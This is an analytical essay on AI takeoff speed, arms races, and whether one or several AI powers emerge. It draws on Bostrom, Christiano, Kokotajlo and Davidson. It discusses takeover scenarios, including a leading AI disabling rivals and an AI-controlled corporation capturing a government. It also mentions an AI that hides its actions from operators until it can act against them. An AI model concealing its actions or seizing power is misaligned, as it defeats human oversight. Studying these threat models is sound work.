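# Slow takeoff, AI arms races, and whether many AI powers are more dangerous than one

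## What is the argument, and what do its terms mean?

In writing on advanced artificial intelligence, *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Researchers disagree about how long that period will last and who will hold power at the end of it. In a *unipolar* outcome, one AI, or one company or government using AI, can overrule everyone else. In a *multipolar* outcome, two or more hold enough power that none can overrule the rest. According to a common argument, a slow takeoff and a close race between developers make a multipolar outcome more likely, and that outcome is more dangerous because the powers can fight each other.

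A short version comes from Dawn Drescher, in *All of Dawn Drescher's Comments + Replies*, a running collection of what she has posted on LessWrong, a forum with a long history of debate about AI risk. Some time after GPT-4 came out in 2023, Drescher asked the forum's readers why so few people work on preventing "AI hell". She meant s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has existed so far. One explanation she expected was that people think such outcomes too unlikely to bother with. She replied to it in an answer under her own question, and then filled in the reasoning when another reader could not see why several AIs should lead to s-risks. Put in order, the steps are these:

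1. A slower takeoff and a closer arms race both raise the risk of a multipolar takeoff.
2. A conflict needs at least two parties.
3. Humans are too weak and too badly coordinated to be much of an adversary for an advanced AI.
4. So a takeoff with a single winner, which Drescher calls "monopolar", is less worrying.

The argument fails without step 3, because a lone AI and humanity would already be two parties. It also needs a premise that Drescher supplies elsewhere in the discussion, that averting s-risks mostly means preventing zero-sum conflict between AIs. Because of that premise, the four steps rank the two outcomes only by s-risk. An AI that met no resistance could still kill everyone, and the steps don't address whether it would.

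Drescher was unsure of the last step. She called her view "perhaps a bit naive" and named two complications. One is "acausal stuff", meaning dealings between agents who cannot communicate but who each reason about what the other would do. The other is "grabby aliens", civilisations that expand through space and might one day meet ours. Either would give a lone AI on Earth someone to conflict with. She ended by wondering whether she should worry more about single winners too. Elsewhere she said she could hardly think of ways in which acausal reasoning would change the analysis of s-risks, and that she preferred to think about ordinary conflict of the kind common in history.

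She put the chance of a multipolar takeoff at maybe 90%, and thought s-risks were 1 to 10% as likely as that. Multiplying these gives 0.9 to 9%. Her overall range, for the time up to shortly after the first superintelligence, was a little wider at 0.1 to 10%. These are guesses, and she called the one-tenth figure a wild guess. She based the 90% largely on how slow the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had been, and said the pace could change at any moment.

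The 1 to 10% compares two overall probabilities. It equals the chance of an s-risk *given* a multipolar takeoff only if single winners never produce s-risks, which is roughly the claim in step 4. If a single winner can also produce them, some of the 0.9 to 9% belongs to the unipolar case.

### Takeoff and its speeds

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the terms of the debate in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of his chapter on speed, describes takeoff as the period from human-level machine intelligence to radical superintelligence. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

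Later writers defined "slow" differently. Drescher uses it for takeoffs that last months or years, which Bostrom would have called moderate, and contrasts them with takeoffs that last minutes. Many people now call a takeoff slow if it lasts years or longer, and fast if it lasts days to months. Since what two authors mean by "slow takeoff" can differ by decades, it is safer to state the length of time.

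Bostrom models the speed itself as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expects the effort to grow once AI reaches human level, first because success attracts money and people, and then because the AI starts doing the work itself. *Crossover* is his term for the point after which the system's own actions drive most of its further improvement, so that each gain speeds up the next.

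An example in *Superintelligence 6* shows how far an ordinary useful tool can be from crossover. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster. If its employees spend about 0.5% of their working time searching, or a couple of minutes a day, they save 0.05% of their working time, and the company's next improvements arrive only 1.0005 times as fast. If Google's products also organised its employees' thoughts, drove their cars and so on, and all of these improved by 10%, the staff might become nearly 10% more productive, and the feedback would start to matter.

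Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff looked likely, though he did not exclude a slow one. The reading group's summary mainly doubts his account of the period before crossover, where he seems to assume, with little support, that strong effort against low resistance will either produce explosive growth on its own or soon lead to crossover. One participant added that developers would probably have used up the easy gains Bostrom mentions, such as buying more hardware or having the machine read the whole internet, before reaching human level. Today's language models support the point about the internet, since they were trained on much of it long before anyone called them human-level.

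Two people who agree on how many years takeoff will last may still be measuring different things. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that Bostrom measures takeoff by capability, and that different definitions can give different answers if a laboratory makes rapid gains internally before it deploys anything. It also separates takeoff from diffusion, which is how quickly existing capabilities change the economy. People who expect a gradual takeoff generally expect the two to move together, while those who expect a rapid one think capability could run far ahead of its visible effects. The difference matters a good deal for a question about power, because a rival can respond only to progress it can see.

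Takeoff speed is also separate from the date when AI becomes as generally capable as humans. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that even the AI 2027 scenario, in which this happens very soon, may be consistent with a gradual path from there to systems far above human level. Progress can also be "continuous", meaning without sudden jumps, and still become very fast towards the end.

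### One power or several

The term "multipolar" comes from international relations, where a pole is a great power. The Munich Security Conference defines a unipolar system as having one great power, a bipolar system as having two, and a multipolar system as having more than two, usually at least four or five. Discussions of AI generally count two powers as multipolar, so a standoff between two AI-armed states qualifies. This broader usage fits the argument, because its second step requires only two parties.

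A *decisive strategic advantage* would lift one actor above the rest. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) quotes Bostrom's definition, "the level of technological and other advantages sufficient to enable complete world domination", then substitutes a stricter test, which requires the leader to have an effective countermeasure to every possible move by its opponents. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) stresses duration, describing a lead that its holder can maintain indefinitely or even widen. The same actor can meet one of these tests and fail another. A state might be able to defeat every rival this year but be unable to counter one particular form of retaliation, or to keep its lead for a decade.

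A *singleton* is a broader idea. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton, and so could a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic. Bostrom also counts a self-enforcing moral code, provided that its followers favour one another strongly enough to draw everybody else in and that it coordinates behaviour across the whole world. A singleton may contain a great variety of independent agents pursuing their own ends, as a liberal state does. But a world government would not qualify if independent space colonies or alien civilisations were within reach of Earth. Drescher's aliens would therefore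 keep her lone AI from being a singleton.

A world can therefore have several powers and a singleton at the same time. If five AI-armed states bound themselves by an agreement that none could break, they would form a singleton even though none of them had won. *Scenarios and branch points* uses the term more narrowly, for a scenario in which a self-improving agent gains a decisive strategic advantage. It lists international treaties as a reason agents might stop short of that advantage and leave the world multipolar. Under Bostrom's definition, a treaty with enough force behind it would instead create a singleton.

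A multipolar *takeoff*, to which Drescher assigned a 90% probability, need not lead to a lasting multipolar *outcome*. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, and *Scenarios and branch points* also allows that a multipolar world may later become one.

It is also unclear what to count. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in a draft on what they call the polarity problem, count superintelligences, so the future is unipolar if one shapes it and multipolar if more than one does. One could instead count projects, meaning the companies or governments that build and run the systems, or count distinct sets of goals. A company that runs ten thousand copies of one model is one project with ten thousand systems, but if the copies all have the same goals, they count as one set. If two rival companies' AIs come to share an aim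 that neither company intended, there are two projects and at least two systems, but again one set of goals, and any fighting that follows may not be between the AIs.

Drescher shifts between these counts from step to step. A slow takeoff and a close race most directly affect how many *projects* stay near the front. Conflict depends on how many sets of *goals* there are and how much they differ. Inferring the second count from the first requires assuming that different projects will produce AIs with different goals.

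Two participants in another forum discussion proposed different definitions of "multipolar". The first would call a situation multipolar whenever it contains agents with non-trivially different values, and thought small differences in training would be enough to produce them, since humans are nearly clones of one another and still disagree about a great deal. The second replied that people care about the distinction only because they worry about conflict, and would call an outcome multipolar only if serious conflict is a significant possibility. The second participant doubted that this condition would hold, but granted that a multipolar takeoff was more likely than not under the first definition. The first participant then conceded that different values are not a sufficient test, because the United States is one actor on the world stage but contains some 330 million people with different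 values. People usually decide whether to call such a group one entity or many by whether its members might fight each other.

If "multipolar" means "serious conflict is possible", the argument's second step is empty, because multipolar outcomes carry a risk of conflict by definition. Single winners also become peaceful by definition, since the world would count as multipolar if two branches of a victorious AI came into conflict. Step 1 would then have to show that a slow takeoff and a close race lead to *hostile* powers, which is much harder than showing that they lead to several. The argument can be tested only if "multipolar" refers to the distribution of power and leaves open whether the powers will fight.

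### Likelihood and harm

"The risk of a multipolar takeoff" can mean the probability that one happens or the harm to expect if it does. Drescher's first step is about the probability, while her remarks about conflict are about the harm. If slowness makes a multipolar takeoff more likely, it does not follow that slowness makes things more dangerous, but the two claims are easy to confuse when "risk" is used for both probability and harm.

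A little algebra keeps them apart. Let *p* be the probability of a multipolar outcome, *M* the expected harm if the outcome is multipolar, and *U* the expected harm if it is unipolar. The total expected harm is

*pM* + (1 − *p*)*U*

If a slower takeoff raises *p* by *d* without changing *M* or *U*, the overall chance of an s-risk changes by *d*(*M* − *U*), which is an increase only if *M* is larger than *U*. Suppose, using invented figures, that a slower takeoff raises *p* from 50% to 90% and that a multipolar outcome carries a 10% chance of an s-risk. If the chance with a single winner is zero, the overall chance rises from 5% to 9%. If it is also 10%, the overall chance stays at 10%, and if it is 20%, the overall chance falls from 15% to 11%.

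Speed may alter *M* and *U* as well. According to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), AI systems that compete for power will probably do so in a world with much better ways to detect, constrain and defend against problematic AI behaviour, some of them AI-based. A takeoff of years would leave more time to develop these than a takeoff of days, whoever gained power. But according to the same paper, knowing what kind of takeoff leads to a unipolar outcome, and what kind will occur, does not settle how high the risk is.

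A multipolar outcome can also bring conflict without an s-risk. One reader argued to Drescher that nobody can blackmail an AI that cares only about paperclips by threatening to simulate torture. The reader suggested that she must be thinking of AIs that are almost aligned, meaning that their aims nearly match what their developers or humanity want. She agreed, and added that GPT-4 already sounded "pretty aligned to me, maybe dangerously so". Her s-risk figure therefore depends on how closely AIs are aligned as well as on how many there are.

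How bad an outcome is also depends on whose scale is used. Drescher estimated that she would accept one second of extreme suffering in exchange for about ten years of extreme bliss, a ratio of roughly 1 to 300 million, though her figure varied greatly between imagined cases. When she combined importance, tractability and neglect, leaving probabilities aside, work on s-risks ranked above other work on existential risk by a factor of 10^12. On such a scale, an s-risk ten times less likely than extinction would still come first. Someone who thinks extinction is about as bad as anything can be would rank the risks differently, even with the same probabilities.

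A single figure for "harm" therefore hides too much, so the comparison between one power and several must cover three harms separately. The first is the loss of human control, up to and including extinction. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* treats this as possible in either case, because many misaligned systems, competing and cooperating among themselves, could exclude humans from power as permanently as one could. The second is permanent rule by a few people who control the decisive AI. An obedient AI and a lasting lead would be enough for this, even without misalignment. The third is s-risk, for which Drescher's threshold is lower than the phrase "AI hell" suggests. When a reader took her to mean a future consisting almost entirely of suffering, she answered that her concern starts at a much smaller scale.

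## Why would a slower takeoff leave several powers standing?

The claim that a longer takeoff makes several powers more likely goes back to chapter 5 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom compares the length of the takeoff with the first project's lead, meaning how much time it is ahead of the second. The first project finishes the takeoff before the second starts if its lead is longer than the takeoff, but the two go through it at almost the same time if the takeoff is many times longer than the lead.

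Bostrom used history to estimate the likely size of the lead. In six technology races of the Cold War, from the fission bomb to missiles with several warheads, the runner-up was between one month and five years behind. A takeoff of hours, days or weeks would mostly be shorter than gaps like these, so he thought it highly unlikely that two projects would go through one at the same time. A takeoff of many years or decades would be much longer than the gaps, so he thought it highly likely that several projects would go through one in parallel, perhaps with none ever far enough ahead to dominate. A takeoff of months or years could easily go either way.

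Rivals can also shorten a lead by copying. Bostrom expected this to work only up to a point, because a project that drops too far behind may be unable to use the leader's advances. Even a rival that watched the leader closely might need many months to switch to a better approach. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the reading group's post on this chapter, one participant doubted it would take that long, since a rival with access to the leader's code could run it. Another replied that the code might suit only the leader's computers, and that the rival might take a while to accept that its own approach was losing.

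### The arithmetic of a lead

Suppose that AI ability, on some measure, doubles every *d* months, and that the second project follows the same curve as the first, *L* months later. After *t* months the leader has grown by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) and the follower by 2^((*t* − *L*)/*d*). Dividing one by the other gives

leader's ability ÷ follower's ability = 2^(*L*/*d*)

For a lead of three months, the results are:

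| Doubling time | Doublings in three months | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.25 | about 1.2 times |
| One month | 3 | 8 times |
| One week | 13 | about 8,000 times |

The time *t* cancels out, so under steady growth the leader stays ahead by the same factor throughout. A longer takeoff spreads the same total growth over more years, so each doubling takes longer and a given lead is worth less. If a takeoff of length *T* multiplies ability by *F*, the leader's advantage is *F*^(*L*/*T*), where the exponent is Bostrom's comparison of the lead with the length of the takeoff. If a takeoff multiplies ability by 1,000 (an invented figure), a three-month lead makes the leader 1.2 times as capable as its rival in a ten-year takeoff, 5.6 times in a one-year takeoff, and 1,000 times in a three-month takeoff.

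How much these factors matter depends on what they measure. Having 1.2 times as many equally good AI researchers as a rival is a modest advantage, but being 1.2 times as good at breaking into computers might be a large one if it gets past a defence that would otherwise hold. The formula also doesn't specify how big an advantage the leader needs to overrule everyone else. In at least one model, the outcome depends on the time needed to attack and defend, and not on the length of the takeoff.

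### Why the shape of the curve matters

Growth need not be steady, and Bostrom did not expect it to be. In one of his examples, takeoff lasts a year and the first project has a six-month lead. The AI takes nine months to reach crossover, where it starts to drive most of its own improvement, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. Although the two projects' takeoffs overlap for six months, the leader reaches strong superintelligence while the follower is still three months short of crossover. Bostrom thought this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage and the opportunity to make it permanent by disabling its competitors.

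The leader stays six months ahead throughout this example, but the gap in ability widens, as the distance between two cyclists does when the first accelerates downhill while the second is still climbing. If the proportions were reversed, with three months to crossover and nine months of slower progress after it, the follower would be three months past crossover when the leader finished, and would probably be much harder to disable.

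Bostrom also sketches a model of such acceleration. Before crossover, people supply a constant effort and the system's ability doubles every 18 months. After crossover, the system adds effort in proportion to its own ability. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and ability grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months, about when the equation goes to infinity and stops describing anything real. If a second project follows the same curve three months later, the leader is about 1.12 times as capable as the follower when the leader reaches crossover. By the time the leader has grown a thousandfold, the follower has reached only about eight times the crossover level, so the leader is more than 120 times as capable.

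All of this extra separation comes after crossover. Grace pointed out in the comments that before crossover most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is then improving about as fast as the leading project. A long approach to crossover therefore keeps rivals close until then, but they may not stay close in the months that follow. Whether a slow takeoff leaves several powers standing depends on whether it is also slow after crossover.

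### Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano became the best-known advocate of the view that takeoff would be slower than Bostrom expected, although what Christiano calls slow could still be over in a few years. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output completes a doubling over some four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one means growth of 100%. Christiano describes the fast view as predicting that growth would go from 3% a year to 3,000% without a period of 30% growth in between. Many takeoffs that Christiano would call slow are moderate by Bostrom's standard, and Bostrom made no firm prediction about how many powers a moderate takeoff would leave.

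Christiano set out the reasoning most briefly in *Arguments about fast takeoff*, a post from the same year. A worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, and a worse version of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI about as generally capable as a person) would have almost as big an impact as AGI. So somebody would build the worse version first, and it would transform the world before AGI existed. He thinks this kind of argument has a great record for past technologies, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

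Christiano answers several objections by applying the argument again. If AGI will improve itself, then a worse AGI will already have been improving itself more slowly. If scaling up a trained model will produce a jump, somebody will have trained a worse model before that. The objection he takes most seriously is that humans and chimpanzees have had very different effects on the world despite having similar brains. If the last system before AGI were like a chimpanzee, it would be of little use and the takeoff would probably be fast. He replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for the ability to do science, whereas developers will try to make each system as useful as they can.

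Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing proponent of fast takeoff, accepts that weaker systems come first but denies that they must have nearly as much effect. An AI that cuts the design of a vaccine from a day to an hour changes little if approval and manufacture take up the rest of the time. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators still has a reason to behave, and gets a chance to act against them only when it can hide everything. On this view, a weaker precursor always exists, perhaps only two hours earlier, but it may have no visible effect on the economy. The two sides disagree about whether AI's usefulness rises with its ability or jumps at a threshold. Christiano's answer about chimpanzees shows why evolution might be a poor guide to that question, but it doesn't rule out thresholds.

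Slow takeoff is defined by world output, not the number of projects, but useful weaker systems attract money and imitators. On this view, by the time a very powerful AI exists, many companies and governments already have slightly less powerful ones, so the leader faces rivals equipped with AI instead of a world that still looks like 2018. *Takeoff speeds* opens with much the same contrast, between a breakthrough within a small group and a continuous acceleration distributed more widely. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, reports hearing people conclude, often citing Christiano, that no project could pull far ahead of the others in such a world, though he gives at least a 30% chance that one could.

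A takeoff that fails Christiano's economic test for slowness could still leave several powers standing. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on LessWrong, divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. If the AI part grows steadily from a very small base, it has no major effect on total output until just before it becomes transformative. AI could then improve gradually, with several projects sharing in the progress, even if world output never doubled over four years before it first doubled in one.

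### Why one firm would struggle to outweigh the world

Christiano made a more direct argument for several powers in 2014, in a guest contribution to Grace's post. New technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at least through a country or a wartime coalition. A small group with better technology still does research more slowly than everyone else put together, unless its advantage is large enough to make up for its size. It also has a reason to sell or lease its inventions, because a technology is worth more when more people use it. War can change that, since customers may be enemies. Even then, he expected allies to share technology until there were at most a handful of competing factions.

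He estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Its output would then be comparable to what $10 trillion buys, still only a modest fraction of the world's total. A thousandfold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He considered a jump of that size conceivable but unlikely.

A factor of 10,000 is a little over 13 doublings. To achieve that within a three-month lead, the team would have to double its productivity about once a week. A project with $100 billion to spend needs only a hundredfold gain to produce as much, which is fewer than seven doublings, or one every two weeks. A billion dollars was a generous budget for an AI project in 2014, but the leading companies now spend many times that, so Christiano's figure overstates the gain they would need.

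One reader objected that a project does not have to match the whole economy. It might only need to overpower the armies of the northern hemisphere, and if it could steal faster than the world economy grew, it would not have to produce anything. Christiano answered that AI looked better suited to production than to war, and that an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to start seizing other people's. He conceded that a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90% if the value of some resource, such as the capacity to do AI research, changed abruptly and nobody had foreseen it. He thought this was not too likely, and even less likely if people saw the change coming. Speed matters here because a gradual change gives others time to buy into whatever is becoming valuable.

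Grace added that even an AI that outproduced all of humanity might not be a single power. Its developer might sell it to many organisations, adapting each version to the buyer's goals. The AI would then have taken over much of the economy, but power would still be spread among its users.

### How fast would self-improvement have to be?

In 2026, the AI researcher Beren Millidge proposed a condition that connects these arguments. One AI can pull away by improving itself only if the time it takes to double its capability (*d*) is much shorter than its lead over the nearest competitor (*L*). Otherwise, the leader is only a few rounds of improvement ahead when its rivals start improving themselves in the same way. Millidge thinks the condition will probably not hold, for two kinds of reason.

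One reason is that improvement may bring diminishing returns. If each gain in ability speeds up further progress in proportion, growth is exponential and the ratio of the leader's ability to its rivals' stays constant. If each gain speeds up progress by less than that, the ratio shrinks. For example, if ability grows with the square of the time spent improving, a leader with a three-month head start is four times as capable as its rival six months after the leader starts, but only about 1.1 times as capable after five years. In Bostrom's model, by contrast, returns increase after crossover and the ratio grows explosively.

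Millidge's evidence for diminishing returns is circumstantial, as he acknowledges. Developers have to keep multiplying the resources that go into training to get the same further reduction in a model's prediction error. This is weak support, because a small reduction in error can come with a large gain in what a model can do. Algorithms also seem to improve by a roughly constant percentage each year, while the number of people and the amount of money devoted to improving them have probably grown exponentially. This is better evidence, because it compares progress with the effort behind it. Millidge mentions Moore's law, the long exponential growth in computing power, as a counterexample, because he believes it did not need exponentially growing investment. It is a weaker counterexample than he allows, since Bostrom says in his notes that investment and staff in the chip industry did rise,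 and that growth per unit of effort was slower than the overall growth rate.

Delays also make it harder for one project to pull far ahead of its rivals. Early theories of self-improvement assumed that an AI would think at about the clock speed of a computer chip, billions of steps a second, and could double its abilities within seconds or hours. Today's models produce at most a few thousand tokens (words or parts of words) a second. Training a successor commonly takes three to six months, however quickly a model comes up with an idea for it, and obtaining chips and electricity takes months or years. A project with a three-month lead might complete only one new generation, or none, before its rivals reached the level it started from. A single generation would have to be an enormous improvement to put the project out of their reach.

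Both reasons could fail. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that once AI can fully automate AI research, software progress could plausibly keep accelerating even with a fixed amount of hardware. Returns to software research would then not be diminishing, and progress would not have to wait for new chips. Training time would matter less if an AI could learn new skills as it worked, as people do, or if much of its ability lay in the ordinary software around the model, which engineers can change without retraining the model. Millidge raises both possibilities himself and describes his doubt about very rapid self-improvement as weak. His condition would also hold at quite ordinary speeds if the lead were long. With a two-year lead and a doubling time of two months, the leader would be ahead by a factor of about 4,000.

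Even a gradual takeoff can be too short to keep rivals close in capability. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reviews a model by the researcher Tom Davidson. He predicts about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. A six-month lead is small compared with the three years, but it would cover at least half of the time between AI that can do all human jobs and significantly superhuman AI, roughly as it would for the two projects in Bostrom's one-year example.

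## Can one actor still win a slow takeoff?

Christiano has described the future as "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". In his 2019 post on soft takeoff, Kokotajlo accepted that description for the sake of argument but thought a single winner was still possible. He put the chance at 30% or more that one project, or one AI, would at some point be able to take over the world. Whether it would try was a separate question. A project with an aligned AI might prefer, for example, to help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects.

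### Thirty years ahead of everyone

Kokotajlo starts with military history. He thinks technology changed so quickly in the industrial era that a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have beaten the whole world. He compares armies from different years using chess's Elo ratings, under which a player 400 points ahead wins about 90% of the time. He guesses that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points ahead of the entire world of 1910. At sea, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within ten years.

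Kokotajlo says he is no historian. One reader objected that German tanks from 1939 would have run out of fuel in the Europe of 1910, because the industry of the time could not have supplied them. Kokotajlo thought Germany would have conquered western Europe before its economy collapsed. A similar objection applies to AI, since the leading companies also depend on suppliers in other countries.

If history runs ten times as fast, 30 years of progress takes three years, and if it runs a hundred times as fast, it takes a little under four months. Nobody got 30 years ahead during the Industrial Revolution, but technology companies often get a few months or a few years ahead of their rivals.

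Kokotajlo argues that a project could pull away by keeping secrets, even if it does less research than the rest of the world combined. In his model, each project makes discoveries and chooses whether to publish or hoard them, and everyone can use whatever is public. Suppose the world publishes 90 new ideas a year, while the leader hoards ten and its nearest rival hoards five. The leader then has 100 new ideas to work with and the rival has 95, although the leader made only a small share of the discoveries. If having more ideas also makes it easier to find new ones, the gap widens faster.

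This works only if the project's secrets don't leak and it can afford not to sell them. Kokotajlo argues that spying would not speed up 10 to 100 times along with the research, because it depends on people and institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. He also points out that AI companies already go years without a profit, and that DeepMind was then losing its parent company something like a billion dollars a year. Investors, a parent company or a government might support a secretive project for five years or so.

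Christiano objected that companies sell access to their inventions because the income pays for more inventions. In an economy growing that fast, a company that hoarded its inventions would soon be poor compared with those that sold access and reinvested. Kokotajlo largely accepted this. Another reader suggested that a company could sell its AI's services without revealing how the AI works. Kokotajlo liked that idea and added that a government could tax the boom to fund a secret project.

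Rivals could also pool their research and shut the leader out. Kokotajlo expected this to be harder than an ordinary trade embargo, because he thought AI progress depends on a few exceptional people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would just be another project that could itself gain a decisive strategic advantage. That is true, but a coalition that included most of the world's economy could overrule everyone outside it without any single company or country having won.

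In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" while the first is a year ahead of the second, and leaks and sales later cut that lead to six months. He equates six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. But if progress were 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years. His argument needs 30 years, which would require progress at least 60 times as fast.

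### The mistake Kokotajlo found

In his 2021 *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo withdrew a key step of his argument. He had confused a lead measured in hoarded ideas with a lead measured in time.

Suppose a rival gains ten ideas a year and the leader has 30 that the rival lacks, which puts the leader three years ahead. If research everywhere then speeds up tenfold, the rival gains 100 ideas a year, and the same 30 ideas put the leader less than four months ahead. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 300 ideas, as many as a 30-year lead would have required at the old speed. The leader now needs a lead only a tenth as long, but each year of lead takes ten times as many ideas, so the acceleration has not brought it any closer to winning.

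Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. If each project relies on its own discoveries, the distance between the cars grows but the gap stays at three seconds, much as in Bostrom's one-year example. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance between them grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks a lot.

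Kokotajlo still held that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough in such a takeoff, and that leads of that length are reasonably common today. He no longer expected that a leader could easily keep one for several years while everything sped up around it. A reader replied that the post's main claim still stood, since a slow takeoff *can* produce a single winner. Kokotajlo agreed, but said the argument now led to nearly the opposite conclusion, because the more widely a takeoff is distributed, the harder it is for anyone to gain a decisive advantage. He gave no new figure to replace the 30%.

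A takeoff can be slow without being widely distributed. Kokotajlo thinks that a corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably win. If it hoarded all of its work and everyone else shared theirs, it would in the long run have 100 ideas for every 70 available to its rivals. Whether that is enough to overrule the world depends on what the extra ideas are for, and he doesn't argue the point in detail. He imagines the corporation, probably already controlled by its own AIs, taking over the American government through lobbying, activism and "some skullduggery" rather than fighting the United States. It would then have a country's resources.

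### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Christiano had agreed that a major power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, but he doubted that smaller actors such as companies could. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson looked for a peaceful way for a country to win.

If two economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes never change. Davidson thinks AGI could make growth itself accelerate, because an economy could then turn its output into more workers, in the form of AIs and robots, which would produce more output. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly. His simplest model is

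*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ ÷ (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is a country's output at the start, *t* is time, and *k* sets how strongly output feeds back into growth. A country's growth rate at any moment is *k* times its current output, so bigger economies grow faster. Take two countries with starting outputs of 3 and 2, and let *k* be 0.01. If *t* is in years, the first initially grows by 3% a year and the second by 2%.

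| Years | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| 20 | 7.5 | 3.3 | 69% |
| 30 | 30 | 5 | 86% |
| 33 | 300 | 5.9 | 98% |

Four months later the leader's output becomes infinite, so the equation is useful only for showing the shape of the curve before then. Little seems to happen for most of the period. The leader gains nine percentage points in the first 20 years and 29 in the next 13. The follower is on the same curve, 16 years and 8 months behind.

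The model leaves out trade. If countries trade freely, the equation applies to a trading bloc as a whole, not to each member. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore has to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States could get there through its lead in AI, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The eightfold rise makes sense only for the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would go from a third to about 2.7, because eight times a quarter would be twice the world's output. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

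No country is self-sufficient. Making advanced chips takes many steps in different countries, and if the United States were cut off from the Dutch company ASML, it would have to rediscover how to build ASML's machines. Davidson treats this as a setback that a determined country might accept. If a break in trade cut every country's output to a third, a country with more than half of the total would still have more than half. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw unless it got terms that let it keep pulling ahead.

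Davidson finds it harder to answer the objection that technology spreads. Countries behind the frontier can copy what others had to discover, which is how Japan and China grew faster than the United States for much of the last century. AGI could strengthen this effect. American companies would have plenty of AI labour, but most of the world's factories and workers are abroad, so the companies would compete to sell their AI's services there. For example, an American AI might show German workers how to build advanced robots in existing German factories. Those robots, and the next generation they helped build, would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that make its own companies rich. Davidson thinks a small group that had seized power might do so, or the United States and its allies might extend today's export controls on chips in order to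 outgrow authoritarian states.

Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He deliberately sets military questions aside, and even a country that outgrew the rest might not be able to overrule everyone. The American economy is already many times the size of Russia's or North Korea's, yet both can deter the United States with nuclear weapons.

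A single company would have a harder time. In Davidson's example, it has a monopoly on the best AI and acquires $1 trillion of machines and factories, while the rest of the world has $400 trillion. To overtake the world in nine months, before it loses its monopoly, the company would have to double its machines and factories every month, since nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. But Davidson expects each doubling to take about a year just after AGI. He later judged the company's chances to be better, because the race to build factories would begin after AI had finished rapidly improving its own software, when the technology would be more advanced.

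In a discussion on LessWrong, Kokotajlo argued that Davidson overestimated how quickly technology would spread. If one country progressed at 100 times the normal speed, he argued, human engineers elsewhere would still need months or years to reverse-engineer its products, which would be obsolete by then. Spying would also become harder once AIs did the research and few people knew the secrets. He concluded that even a small nation could outgrow the rest of the world if it began its intelligence explosion years, or perhaps only months, before anyone else and nobody attacked or blockaded it.

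Davidson answered that other countries would have AI to help them copy. He granted that a six-month lead might leave their AI too far behind to help if progress were as fast as in the scenario *AI 2027*, where AI goes from superhuman coding to superintelligence in about nine months. But he expected the others to get equally good AI once software progress slowed, perhaps with years of factory-building left. Kokotajlo expected the factories to multiply too quickly for that. Kokotajlo's case is therefore strongest when takeoff is fast. If takeoff takes several years, a country six months behind has AI nearly as good as the leader's, so Davidson's answer is more convincing.

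### Would a multipolar start last?

Even if no one has won by the end of takeoff, someone may win later. Davidson points out that less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that was far ahead for only a few years could use that time to claim most of the solar system's resources and keep its advantage after others had caught up with its technology. A bloc that outgrew the rest might also split, with some of its members outgrowing the others. If 51 of 100 equal actors can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or binding commitments could prevent this, and that a single country's government could prevent a breakaway inside its borders.

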